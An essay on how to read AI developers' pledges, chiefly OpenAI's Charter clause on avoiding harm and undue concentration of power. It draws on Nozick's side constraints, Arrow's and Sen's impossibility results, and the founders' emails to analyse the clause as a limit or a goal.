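# Reading AI developers' pledges to humanity as limits on harm and concentrated power

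## What the clause says and what is needed to read it

Several companies that build the most capable AI systems have made written promises to humanity as a whole. Google DeepMind says its mission is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", and Anthropic wrote "the long-term benefit of humanity" into its certificate of incorporation. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compared these with the equivalent statements from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and found the aspirations "remarkably similar". OpenAI's Charter, a short statement of principles, also makes a more specific promise about what the company will avoid. The negative reading of such a pledge treats it as a list of things the developer must not do, with no duty to produce benefit.

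### The text and its standing

The promise is one sentence under the heading "Broadly distributed benefits". OpenAI commits to "use any influence we obtain over AGI's deployment" to ensure that AGI "is used for the benefit of all". It also commits to "avoid enabling" two kinds of use of "AI or AGI": those that "harm humanity" and those that "unduly concentrate power". OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

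The two halves differ in scope as well as in direction. The positive half covers only AGI, and only to the extent that OpenAI gains influence over it. The negative half covers "AI or AGI", so it already applies to the products OpenAI sells today. Within the negative half, only the ban on concentrating power is qualified, by the word "unduly", and nothing else in the Charter explains how much concentration is undue.

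"To avoid" could depend on either "commit" or "use any influence". On the first reading, OpenAI promises outright not to enable such uses. On the second, avoiding them is one more purpose for which OpenAI will use whatever influence it gets. The first reading is more natural, since influence over the deployment of AGI would be an odd way to avoid misuse of systems that fall short of AGI.

OpenAI published the Charter in April 2018. Clark (2018), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, described it as recently published when he appeared before a House of Representatives subcommittee on 18 April as OpenAI's strategy and communications director, and he attached the full text. The sentence on benefit, harm and power has the same wording there as in the copy on OpenAI's site on 24 June 2026. The mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings has changed more. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission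 statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that the early filings included the aim that benefits be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible", and that the filing for 2024 dropped that phrase and every mention of safety. The Charter has stated the remaining aim, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, as the mission since 2018, so the change partly brought the tax filing into line with the Charter. It also removed the filings' only words about how the benefits should be distributed among people.

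On 26 April 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published five principles that now stand alongside the Charter: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Under democratisation, Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, promises to "resist" the consolidation of power, where the Charter has "avoid enabling". This change of verb bears on whether the pledge is a limit at all. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, treated the post as the new version of the 2018 Charter and pointed out that it drops the promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first and to help it instead. In June the company's public policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026) named the five principles as its guide and omitted the Charter.

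But Altman's post neither mentions nor withdraws the Charter, and OpenAI has a legal reason to keep it. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which allowed OpenAI's restructuring to proceed, the company agreed that its new for-profit corporation will publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, reads this as a duty to adopt the Charter as well as publish it, and has asked OpenAI to confirm that the stop-and-assist promise still holds. No report of the Charter's removal had appeared by early December 2026.

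The agreement protects the mission more firmly than it protects the Charter. OpenAI's nonprofit parent must give the California Attorney General 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the for-profit's mission. The list of changes that require notice does not include edits to the Charter.

### Four ways to release one model

To test what the clause rules out, suppose a developer has trained a model well ahead of its rivals' models. The model can speed up drug discovery and repair insecure software, but it can also help a user attack that software or design a pathogen. The developer could license it to only one government, to ten firms it has vetted, to everyone, or to no one.

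Licensing the dangerous abilities to one government puts them under public authority, if that government answers to its citizens, but also gives it abilities that no other state or domestic opponent has. Weaker deals of this kind exist. Desmarais recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the US administration unfettered military access to its models, and OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Department of War on the 28th.

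Ten vetted firms would compete with one another, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November 2026, presents competition as a safeguard against concentrated power. But everyone else would depend on those ten firms. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) reject a future with power concentrated "among a few companies, governments, or individuals", which on its face counts against both the ten firms and the single government.

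One aim of the same essay is to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI". Releasing the model to everyone fits that aim, but it also gives the model to the few people who want to make a pathogen, a danger Altman himself raises. Wide access also doesn't determine who holds power. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that OpenAI can supply everyone and remain the central provider. A central provider can change the terms or switch the service off.

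Withholding the model prevents customers from misusing it but denies everyone its benefits. OpenAI has done this on a small scale. According to Not For Private Gain, the chair of its safety committee testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have since gone much further in words. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future. Unlike not building a model, licensing it to no one leaves the developer able to use it in-house, so this option may concentrate power more than any of the others.

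### Limits, goals and the trouble with "the benefit of all"

A goal is a state of affairs to bring about or maximise, by whatever permitted means work best. OpenAI's mission is a goal in this sense, because the company will count it as fulfilled even if its work only helps others to achieve the result. A side constraint is a limit on an agent's own acts that holds even when breaking it would lead to fewer violations overall. The philosopher Robert Nozick named the idea and gave its best-known defence in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974).

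A goal and a side constraint can require different actions in difficult cases. Suppose two rival developers are each about to license a comparable model to a regime that will use it to crush its opposition, and both will drop their plans if our developer supplies one such regime first. A developer whose goal is to have as few of these deals as possible should make the deal, while a developer under a side constraint should refuse, even though two regimes will then get models instead of one.

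Aggregation means combining many people's preferences, judgments or welfare into one ranking or verdict. Elections do this with votes, and cost-benefit analysis does it with money. A theory of benefit is an account of what makes people's lives, or humanity's condition, better. Philosophers have proposed pleasant experience, getting what one wants, and a list of goods such as health, knowledge and friendship. Aggregation and benefit are separate problems, because a developer might know exactly what would improve each person's life and still not know how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. It could also put the four options to a worldwide vote without any view about what is good for the voters.

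AI developers have offered pieces of a theory of benefit. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) has five pillars, among them prosperity that "empowers every person to pursue a good life", which leaves each person to decide what a good life is. Altman speaks of agency, happiness and fulfilment, and concedes that OpenAI may at times have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". He does not say how much empowerment to give up for how much resilience, and people who care more about one than the other would answer differently.

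The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that there is a limit to how well any rule can settle this kind of disagreement. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into one consistent collective ranking while meeting three mild conditions. The first is that if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too. The second is that the collective order of any two options depends only on how people order those two. The third is that no one person's ranking always prevails.

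The release of the model shows the problem on a small scale. Suppose there are three groups of equal size. The first fears misuse above all and ranks the single government first, the ten firms second and release to everyone last. The second wants competition with some screening and ranks the firms first, everyone second and the government last. The third distrusts corporations and ranks everyone first, the government second and the firms last. Two of the three groups prefer the government to the firms, two prefer the firms to everyone, and two prefer everyone to the government, so every option loses to another by majority vote. By Arrow's theorem, a developer who replaces majority voting with another rule must give up one of the theorem's conditions.

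The theorem applies only to rankings, so a developer could avoid it by also knowing how much each person stood to gain or lose and adding up the amounts. But the developer would then need a common scale for gains and losses across billions of lives, and it could hardly build one without a theory of benefit.

All this makes a purely negative pledge attractive. The developer can check each option separately against the prohibitions, rule out those that fail, and choose freely from the rest (the permitted set), even on the basis of profit. If release to everyone fails because it enables grave harm, and the single government fails because it concentrates power unduly, then the ten firms remain, perhaps along with withholding. The circle among the three groups no longer matters, because nobody has to say which option is best for humanity.

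Critics can also hold a company to a prohibition more easily than to a promise to benefit humanity. Lévesque argues that the leading AI companies, whatever their legal structure, favour the market when it conflicts with their mission. A promise to benefit humanity does little to stop that, since almost any profitable product benefits somebody. A ban on particular acts could stop it, provided that outsiders can tell when the company has broken the ban.

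### Two questions, and the steps to an answer

The argument then depends on whether the prohibitions are as undemanding as they look, and can be applied without adding up gains and losses across people and without a theory of benefit. They may require aggregation, because the Charter's phrase is "harm humanity", not "harm anyone", and each of the four options leaves some people worse off and others better off. If a use harms humanity only when the losses outweigh the gains, the developer still has to add them up. The prohibitions may also require a theory of benefit, because harming people is usually understood as making them worse off, and it is hard to recognise what is worse without some idea of what is better.

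A pledge can pass one of these tests and fail the other. A ban on making even one person worse off would require an account of what "worse off" means, but no adding up across people. If the ban instead covered any use that most people oppose, applying it would mean counting the people opposed, without needing an account of what is good.

To judge the four options under the clause, a reader has to take six steps, roughly in this order.

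1. Decide whether the clause sets a limit or a goal. If it sets a goal, the developer may license to one dangerous customer in order to prevent two worse deals.
2. Test whether the developer can apply each prohibition without combining people's values, or whether the weighing comes back in through a word like "humanity".
3. Fix what counts as harm to humanity: which people, how bad, and compared with what. Withholding a model that would have cured a disease is a harm on some answers and merely a missed benefit on others.
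4. Fix when a concentration of power is undue. The single government, the ten firms and the developer that keeps the model to itself all hold power that others lack.
5. Judge what the developer enables and how much risk it may take. The customer does the harm, if anyone does, and at the time of licensing the developer has only probabilities to go on.
6. Resolve conflicts. Wide release guards against concentrated power and raises the danger of misuse, while a narrow licence does the opposite, so the two prohibitions may between them strike out every option on the list.

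## Deciding whether the clause sets a limit or a goal

It usually makes no difference whether the Charter's clause on power is a limit or a goal, because turning away a dangerous customer satisfies both. The distinction matters when taking part in one concentration of power would prevent several others.

### Rights as limits and rights as goals

Nozick distinguished rights as limits from rights as goals in the third chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He first imagined a theory concerned only with rights that treats them as a goal, so the right act is the one that minimizes total violations, weighted by seriousness. He called this a "utilitarianism of rights" because it keeps utilitarianism's method of choosing the best total and changes only what is added up. In his own view, a person's rights limit what others may do to that person, whatever they are trying to achieve, rather than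 counting toward a total.

Nozick gives the example of a mob that will rampage and violate many people's rights unless somebody first violates the rights of one innocent person. A utilitarian of rights would violate that person's rights to stop the mob. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* explains that, in Nozick's view, this misunderstands what a constraint is. If officials may violate one person's rights to protect other people's, that person's rights were never side constraints.

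Nozick's reason is that people lead separate lives. A student who skips a party to prepare for an exam gives something up for her own later good. A society has no life of its own in which losses and gains could balance this way, so when a ruler sacrifices one citizen for the rest, one person loses and others gain. Nozick connected this with people's ability to live by a plan of their own, which he thought gives a life its meaning.

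Nozick's argument fits the Charter awkwardly, because the clause protects "humanity" and he denied that any such collective has a good of its own. A reader who wants to use his argument has to read the clause as protecting each person individually, for example from falling under someone's unchecked power.

### One deal to stop five

Suppose five rival developers are each about to give a different government exclusive use of a model strong enough to keep that government in office for good. Our developer is still ahead, and it can stop all five by giving a sixth government exclusive use of its own model, because that government will then cut off the rivals' supply of chips. If our developer signs this deal, the citizens of one country will lose the power to remove their rulers, instead of the citizens of five.

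As in the smaller case with two rivals, a developer that reads the clause as a goal signs. Unless it doubts its forecast, refusing would break the pledge. A developer that reads the clause as a limit refuses, but it can still publish what it knows, warn the opposition in the five countries, offer them defensive software or go to court. A side constraint rules out some means of pursuing a goal, but the developer may still have the goal.

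A side constraint applies to each act, so it doesn't allow the developer to trade a violation now for fewer later. This is why it is wrong to dismiss such a refusal, as people sometimes do, as a wish to keep one's own hands clean. Suppose the five later deals would be the developer's own, because it is running out of money and will have to sign five bad contracts next year unless it signs one now. If all it wanted was the cleanest possible record, it would sign, but a side constraint forbids this deal too.

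### Building first to prevent a dictatorship

OpenAI's founders argued about this kind of problem before they wrote the Charter. OpenAI (2024) published many of their emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* while Musk, one of the founders, was suing the company. OpenAI chose the emails to support its side, so they are better evidence of how the founders reasoned than of who behaved well.

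The reasoning predates OpenAI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the released messages, opens with an email Altman sent Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In November he proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent before OpenAI released a technology that might endanger humanity, which is closer to a limit.

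By July 2017 the plan had become more ambitious. Ilya Sutskever, another founder, listed what OpenAI would need to build safe AGI, and one item was to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He hoped OpenAI would get exclusive access to chips from Cerebras, a start-up, and so move far ahead of its competitors. With enough money, he wrote, OpenAI had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born".

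On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They said they shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's laboratory DeepMind, might create one.

Together, the emails contain an argument for building AGI first. Somebody will build it, and whoever does so first may be able to rule. The founders would misuse that position less than the likely winner would, so they should get there first, and by a wide margin. This argument treats preventing dictatorship as a goal, which allows a developer to build up the kind of lead it fears others having.

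The weak step in the argument is the developer's claim to be more trustworthy than the likely winner, because every developer can make that claim and few will judge themselves less trustworthy. If six developers accept the argument, all six will try for a decisive lead. The September letter shows how fast such trust can fail, even among allies. It was mainly about its writers' fear that Musk would keep absolute control of AGI.

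Musk had asked for enough board seats to control the company at first, and said that his control would soon shrink to about a quarter of the influence on a board of sixteen. In their letter, Sutskever and Brockman told him that joining forces offered the greatest chance of success, but they objected to a structure "where you could become a dictator if you chose to". They added that the objection was stronger because some other structure could avoid the danger. On balance, they treated avoiding dictatorship as a goal, though their willingness to give up their best chance of success looks like acceptance of a limit. People pursuing a goal would care whether an alternative existed, whereas a limit would have ruled out Musk's terms even without one.

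A message Brockman wrote on 31 January 2018 is closer to setting a limit. He called for a major expansion of OpenAI, but also wrote that its leaders were "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". The Charter, with its stop-and-assist promise, followed in April.

### Avoid, resist, minimise

The Charter's wording, "avoid enabling", supports reading the clause as a limit. It concerns the developer's own contribution, so a developer can comply fully by refraining, however many deals other companies sign. In the five-deal case, signing counts as enabling regardless of the rivals' deals. This argument assumes that the sentence is an outright promise, which is the more natural reading.

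In the principles of April 2026, Altman pledges to "resist" a consolidation of power that might happen anywhere, through anyone's model. A company cannot resist it just by refraining from contributing to it, and can resist to a greater or lesser degree. A developer could sign one deal that concentrates power to prevent five others, and describe that deal as resistance. However, Altman names wide access and democratic decisions as the means of resisting, and an exclusive licence to one government is neither.

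Altman writes that OpenAI has a responsibility to build and deploy AI "in a way that minimizes harm". This is a narrower goal, since it concerns harm from OpenAI's own products. It covers local harms and corrosive effects on society as well as catastrophes, and no company with hundreds of millions of users could reduce all of those to zero. Altman also expects "relaxing constraints with more evidence", so the constraints are tools that OpenAI adjusts as it learns what reduces harm. A side constraint in Nozick's sense, by contrast, doesn't loosen just because breaking it turns out to do more good.

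The verb alone is limited evidence, because "minimise" often means only "keep low" in ordinary English and Altman was writing a blog post. Still, each change shifts the focus from the company's own acts towards results. The Charter is the better text to rely on for a reader who wants a limit.

### The rules OpenAI and others write for models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, is much closer to a list of limits. In the October 2025 edition, the top level consists of "root" rules that no user or outside developer can override. OpenAI calls these rules "mostly prohibitive". They require models to avoid behaviour that could contribute to catastrophic risks, cause direct physical harm, break laws or undermine the order of authority among instructions. Separate "red-line principles" bind the company as well. For example, OpenAI says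 that nobody should ever use its models for mass surveillance and that it will not allow uses that erode participation in civic processes. The last promise is similar to the Charter's clause on power but more concrete.

The same document gives "minimizing harm" as a general principle and describes some of its rules as aimed at minimising risk. So the rules take the form of limits but exist partly to serve a goal. Similarly, a city can forbid drivers to run red lights in order to reduce accidents without letting each driver decide which red lights serve that purpose.

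OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and that OpenAI doesn't want its models to pursue this goal autonomously. The founders reasoned from the goal, but if models used OpenAI's view of what is good for society to choose which instructions to obey, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is an argument for the negative reading, and it's hard to confine to models, because a company that decides for itself which deals benefit humanity is also adjudicating morality, on a larger scale.

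A newer edition appeared on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models increasingly need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, and it organises the guidance around five values, including harm minimisation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm now means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Respecting boundaries is a limit, while accounting for consequences is closer to a goal.

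Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found the red lines unchanged and the order of authority fundamentally the same. He still describes the principles as deontological, meaning they judge acts by rules and duties instead of by results alone. Among the changes he dislikes, the new edition puts less emphasis at root level on preventing physical harm and moves the rule on controlling side effects down to a level that users can override. He also notes the addition that matters most for a clause about enabling others, an instruction that a model should not get around a prohibition by delegating the act or doing it indirectly.

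Other companies have written limits of the same kind. Microsoft's AI division published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the 37-page draft centres on human control and will guide models from 2027. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, reports that it bans certain actions outright and that Microsoft has asked the public for comments. A model must fail at a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal (September 2026) in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, which puts the limit above the goal. When Anthropic announced a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it explained that it keeps a few "hard constraints" for especially high-stakes behaviour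 because bright lines can make a model's actions "more predictable, transparent, and testable", though people can apply such rules badly in situations nobody foresaw.

None of this proves that the Charter's clause is a limit on the company. A developer could sell tightly constrained models and still sign one deal to prevent five other deals.

### The paradox of deontology

The best-known objection to side constraints is that they seem irrational. If concentrating power is bad enough to forbid, it's hard to see why anyone should forbid an act that would leave power less concentrated. Whatever is wrong with the developer's one deal is also wrong with each of the five deals it would prevent. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology, and Nozick raised it himself.

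Samuel Scheffler gave the objection to moral constraints its standard form in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). He defended a personal prerogative, a permission to give one's own life and projects more weight than an impartial observer would. A violinist may keep playing even if she could do more good as a surgeon. But he found no comparable justification for constraints, the rules that forbid people to bring about the best outcome even when they are willing to. Shelly Kagan, in *The Limits of Morality* (1989), rejected the prerogative as well. He argued that the badness of harm, which people cite to defend constraints, is a reason to reduce harm and so supports breaking a constraint whenever doing so prevents more harm of the same kind.

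In *Prerogatives, Restrictions, and Rights* (2005), Eric Mack replies to Scheffler that anyone who accepts his reason for the prerogative must also accept restrictions. The prerogative exists so that a person need not sacrifice herself for the best overall result, but it does little for her if everyone else may force that sacrifice on her. In the five-deal case, the restriction protects the citizens of the sixth country, who have no duty to live under a permanent ruler so that five other peoples can avoid it. Because the restriction protects those citizens, it doesn't matter that the developer is a company with no life of its own to protect.

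Frances Kamm replies in the second volume of *Morality, Mortality* (1996) that a moral rule gives everyone a certain status. If nobody may use one person to prevent five similar wrongs, then all six people are highly inviolable, and the five keep that status even when wrongdoers violate it. If the rule allowed the trade, others would be permitted to use any of the six to prevent enough similar wrongs. Kagan answered that people might equally care about being "saveable". A morality that permits the trade makes everyone easier to rescue, so Kamm has to explain why inviolability is more important.

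In *Are Deontological Constraints Irrational?* (2011), Michael Otsuka starts from an older principle that forbids doing evil so that good may come of it. Most people accept this principle when the good is only a larger sum of happiness. The paradox arises when the good is the prevention of that same evil, and a defender of constraints has to explain why this should make no difference.

Mack's and Kamm's replies are fairly convincing for the five-deal case, in which the citizens of one country suffer so that others can be free. They are much less convincing when the same people are at risk either way, as in the founders' argument. If somebody's AGI will rule everyone, a milder ruler spares the same people who would suffer under a harsher one. Nobody loses for somebody else's benefit, so the separateness of persons gives little reason to refuse. Bernard Williams described a small version of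 this case in 1973. A traveller called Jim can save nineteen of twenty captives by shooting one of them, and if he declines, a soldier will shoot all twenty. Williams thought that Jim should probably shoot. But the captives are begging Jim to do it, whereas nobody has asked humanity whether it would accept OpenAI as the milder ruler.

A pledge can also be defended as a limit without resolving the paradox. A developer might accept that only outcomes ultimately matter and still bind itself to a limit, because its case-by-case forecasts are unreliable and tend to favour its own interests. In 2017 Sutskever expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years. A company that can be this wrong about its own field should hesitate to commit a certain wrong now to prevent five predicted ones. The objection, which J. J. C. Smart made famous in 1956 as a charge of rule worship, is that this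 defence fails whenever the developer can see clearly that breaking the rule would do more good. But a developer will rarely have such clarity about a promise concerning AGI, and outsiders can't verify its claim to have it.

### Goal-rights

Amartya Sen proposed a middle way in *Rights and Agency* (1982). Nozick had answered Sen's earlier work on social choice by keeping rights out of any ranking of outcomes, but Sen included them. In a goal-rights system, fulfilling a right counts towards how good a state of affairs is, and violating one counts against it, apart from any effect on welfare. People then choose their acts by their consequences, including the effects on rights. In Sen's main example, a woman can save a friend from a beating by a racist gang only by breaking into another man's room to find out where the friend is. A strict constraint against breaking in forbids it. Ordinary utilitarianism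 might not recommend it either, if the gang is large and enjoys the beating enough. Sen's system lets her break in because a beating violates a more important right than an intrusion does.

Sen also allowed the value of an outcome to depend on who is judging it. A person who would commit a violation may count it as worse than a bystander would. Suppose our developer counts a deal of its own as *w* times as bad as a rival's. If signing one deal would stop five by rivals, the developer refuses whenever *w* is greater than 5. If *w* is 10, it won't sign one deal to stop five, but it will sign one to stop eleven.

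This explains why most people would refuse in some cases and not in others. But it has a serious drawback as a reading of a pledge, because the answer depends on *w*, which the Charter doesn't mention. A developer that sets *w* after seeing the deal can justify either answer.

### Thresholds and the return of counting

Few people think a constraint should hold whatever happens. If signing one bad licence were the only way to prevent human extinction, most would want the developer to sign. Nozick left open, in a footnote, whether constraints give way to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". According to threshold deontology, a constraint holds until respecting it would lead to a certain level of harm, and above that level the right choice depends on the consequences.

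Richard Arneson's *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) criticizes Nozick in a way that leaves room for such a view. Arneson admires Nozick's account of side constraints but accuses him of treating good arguments that rights resist trade-offs to some extent as if they showed that rights resist every trade-off.

The following table shows what the developer should do under each reading if the threshold is fifty deals and *w* is 10. Both numbers are illustrative.

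| Reading of the clause | One deal stops five by rivals | One deal stops five of its own later | One deal stops a hundred by rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| As few concentrations as possible, by anyone | Sign | Sign | Sign |
| As few as possible by the developer itself | Refuse | Sign | Refuse |
| Goal-rights, own deals counting tenfold | Refuse | Sign | Sign |
| Side constraint with a threshold | Refuse | Refuse | Sign |
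| Side constraint without a threshold | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

A limit was attractive because it avoided counting, but a threshold requires counting again. To know whether it has reached fifty, the developer must decide whether a takeover in a country of a billion people counts the same as one in a country of a million, and whether ten partial losses of democratic control make one complete loss. Any answer adds up losses across many people, and the developer needs one even when the constraint holds, because it has to show that the total is still below the threshold.

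Larry Alexander argued in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) that the line itself is also hard to defend. If the threshold is fifty deals, the developer must refuse to sign when forty-nine are at stake and let all forty-nine happen, but a fiftieth deal, no worse than the others, makes it right to sign. Supporters of thresholds can reply that many sound rules have blurred or arbitrary boundaries, such as the legal driving age. But legislators set the driving age before anyone applies for a licence, and OpenAI has not published a threshold.

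We could set a threshold by comparing individuals one at a time instead of adding people up. The constraint would then give way only when refusing would leave someone far worse off than signing would leave anyone. But the number of people at stake would make no difference, so five deals would count the same as five thousand. The emergencies that make people want a threshold are terrible largely because of how many people they affect.

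It is better to leave the threshold out of the clause. Michael Walzer argued in 1973 that a politician who does wrong to avert a disaster may be right to do it but is still guilty and should acknowledge it. A developer could treat its pledge the same way. It would read "avoid enabling" as a limit with no exceptions, so signing the one deal would always break the promise. If it believed that an emergency left it no choice, it would have to say publicly that it had broken the pledge and explain why. It couldn't use calculations that favored the deal to claim that it had kept the promise.

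## Testing whether prohibitions avoid combining people's values

A pledge made up only of prohibitions seems to escape Arrow's theorem because it doesn't produce a collective ranking. If it rules out release to a single government and release to everyone, it does so because of what those releases would enable, so those prohibitions would stay the same even if half the world came to prefer a different option.

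This argument assumes that someone has already written the list, that readers agree on what its words cover, and that nobody objects to how the developer chooses among the remaining options. It also assumes that what the list forbids doesn't depend on what people prefer. When it does, the prohibitions can fail in a way that Arrow's theorem doesn't describe.

### Sen's liberal paradox

Most people think that some matters are a person's own business. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) proved that this belief can conflict with the Pareto principle, which seems even less controversial. Under this principle, society doesn't choose an option if everyone prefers another one that is available. Sen's condition for liberty requires only that at least two people each be decisive over at least one pair of options. If a person is decisive over *x* and *y* and prefers *x*, society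 doesn't choose *y* while *x* is available. Sen showed that no rule for social choice can meet both conditions for every possible set of preferences.

In his example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once banned for obscenity, and two people called Prude and Lewd. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it.

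1. Whether Lewd reads a book is Lewd's business. He prefers reading it to nobody reading it, so society must not choose "nobody reads it".
2. Whether Prude reads a book is Prude's business. He prefers nobody reading it to reading it himself, so society must not choose "Prude reads it".
3. Both of them prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it. By the Pareto principle, society must not choose "Lewd reads it".

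No options are left, even though each step removed only one option and none of the steps ranked all the options or added anything up. So a developer can't defend its rules just by pointing out that they only remove options, because rules that remove options based on what people want may remove all of them.

Suppose a developer can license a medical model to only one of two countries, and promises to respect each country's decision about whether to use it. The cautious country would prefer that nobody use the model, but would rather use it under its own strict rules than leave it to its reckless neighbour. The neighbour wants the model but thinks the cautious country's struggling hospitals need it more. These rankings match those of Prude and Lewd in Amartya Sen's liberal paradox. If the developer also promises never to choose an option that both countries like less than another, it cannot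 keep both promises.

The Charter's sentence is open to this problem if we keep both halves. Whatever "the benefit of all" means, it would be odd to say an outcome achieves it when everybody likes that outcome less than another the developer could have chosen. The purely negative reading includes no duty to benefit everyone, so the developer breaks no promise by giving the licence to the neighbour, even though both countries would have preferred the opposite.

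Saari and Petron, in *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, explain which preferences cause contradictions of Sen's kind. One person's choice has a strong negative externality when somebody else ranks the same two options in the opposite order, with at least one other option in between. Lewd's choice to read the book has this effect on Prude, who ranks "nobody" first and "Lewd" last. They prove that everyone suffers at least one such effect in every contradiction of this kind, and that the contradictions disappear if people may decide a matter only when their choice has no such effect on anyone.

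That limit is sensible for music in public parks, which is close to one of their own examples, but it is much less useful to a developer. A licence for a very powerful model strongly affects a great many people, and to apply the limit the developer would have to find out how each of them ranks the options, which prohibitions were supposed to make unnecessary.

### Nozick's reply and the game-form account

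Nozick thought Sen was wrong to make rights part of how society ranks options. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* he wrote that rights "set the constraints within which a social choice is to be made". If Nozick has a right to live in Massachusetts or New York and picks Massachusetts, he removes every option in which he lives in New York before society ranks the rest. His choice fixes that one feature of the world, regardless of how he ranks complete descriptions of the world that include everyone else's address.

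Other writers made this precise. In 1981, Peter Gärdenfors described rights by the sets of outcomes that a person or group can guarantee, and in 1985 Robert Sugden introduced the now standard formulation, the game form. Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, reprinted the fullest early version, which he wrote with Wulf Gaertner and Prasanta Pattanaik in 1992. A game form lists the players, the strategies open to each, the possible outcomes, and the outcome of each combination of strategies, but leaves out the players' preferences. Having a right means being free to choose any of one's permitted strategies while others keep to theirs.

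Their main example shows how much this differs from Sen's account. A conformist and a nonconformist each own a white shirt and a blue one, and each must choose without knowing what the other will wear. The conformist most wants both to wear white, then both to wear blue. If they don't match, he would rather be the one in blue. Wearing white risks his worst outcome, in which the other man wears blue, so he plays safe and wears blue. The nonconformist least wants both to wear blue, so he also plays safe, by wearing white.

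The conformist now wishes he had worn white. If he is decisive over that pair of outcomes in Sen's sense, society has violated his right. But he chose his own shirt and nobody interfered, so it's hard to see what anyone did wrong. Sen's account goes wrong here because it ties the right to a preference over whole outcomes, which no one person controls.

Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, classify accounts of rights by whether they concern outcomes or actions and whether they depend on preferences. Sen's account concerns outcomes and depends on preferences, while the game-form account concerns actions and does not depend on preferences. Some rights give their holder nothing to choose, such as the right not to be arrested without a warrant, which restricts what the police may do. Suzumura and his co-authors add that a state which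 executes a man for his religion violates his rights even if he wants to be a martyr.

A pledge to avoid enabling certain uses of AI resembles the rule about warrants. It forbids the developer from taking some actions without giving anyone else a vote. Such prohibitions can't produce Sen's empty set, because what they rule out doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, as long as they leave the developer at least one permitted action.

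Sen answered that moving rights out of the ranking does not remove the conflict he identified, and on this point the game-form theorists agree with him. If Prude and Lewd each have a copy of the book, Prude prefers not to read his and Lewd prefers to read his, whatever the other does. So Lewd reads and Prude doesn't, though both would have preferred that Prude read and Lewd not. Suzumura and his co-authors concede that the problem "persists under virtually every plausible concept of individual rights".

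The same kind of result can arise without meddlesome readers. Two hostile governments, for example, might each be able to license a model for cyberattacks. Each wants it whatever the other does, but both would rather neither had it than both. If neither license is harmful enough on its own to be prohibited, the pledge allows the developer to license the model to both, and they end up with the outcome they like less. A treaty could prevent this, but a purely negative pledge doesn't oblige the developer to wait for one.

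Defining freedom differently does not help either. Republican philosophers such as Philip Pettit hold that people are unfree when someone could interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. Christian List argued in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* (2004) that freedom in this sense is formally very similar to Sen's minimal liberty, and so also conflicts with the Pareto principle.

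Sen also objected that people often care about what a right brings about, whoever makes the choice. A Hindu may have a right to be cremated, for example, though others must carry it out after he dies. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) returned to the theorem as another case in which social choice needs more information than people's rankings, and discussed the right not to have smoke blown in one's face. A legislator could ban smoking in public places, or ban it only when somebody objects. Choosing sensibly between these rules of the game requires judging which will keep the smoke away.

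Similarly, "avoid enabling" might require a developer to vet its customers, monitor them, or refuse them altogether, depending on what will keep the model away from people who want to make a pathogen.

His other complaint was that the game-form account is inflexible, because it does not allow a small violation of rights to prevent a large one. Sugden (1993), in *Rights*, replied that there are good reasons not to allow this if rights matter because people would agree to them as terms for living together. This argument fits a pledge better than it fits most rights, since a pledge already resembles a contract. However, OpenAI wrote its pledge without involving most of the people who would be parties to that contract.

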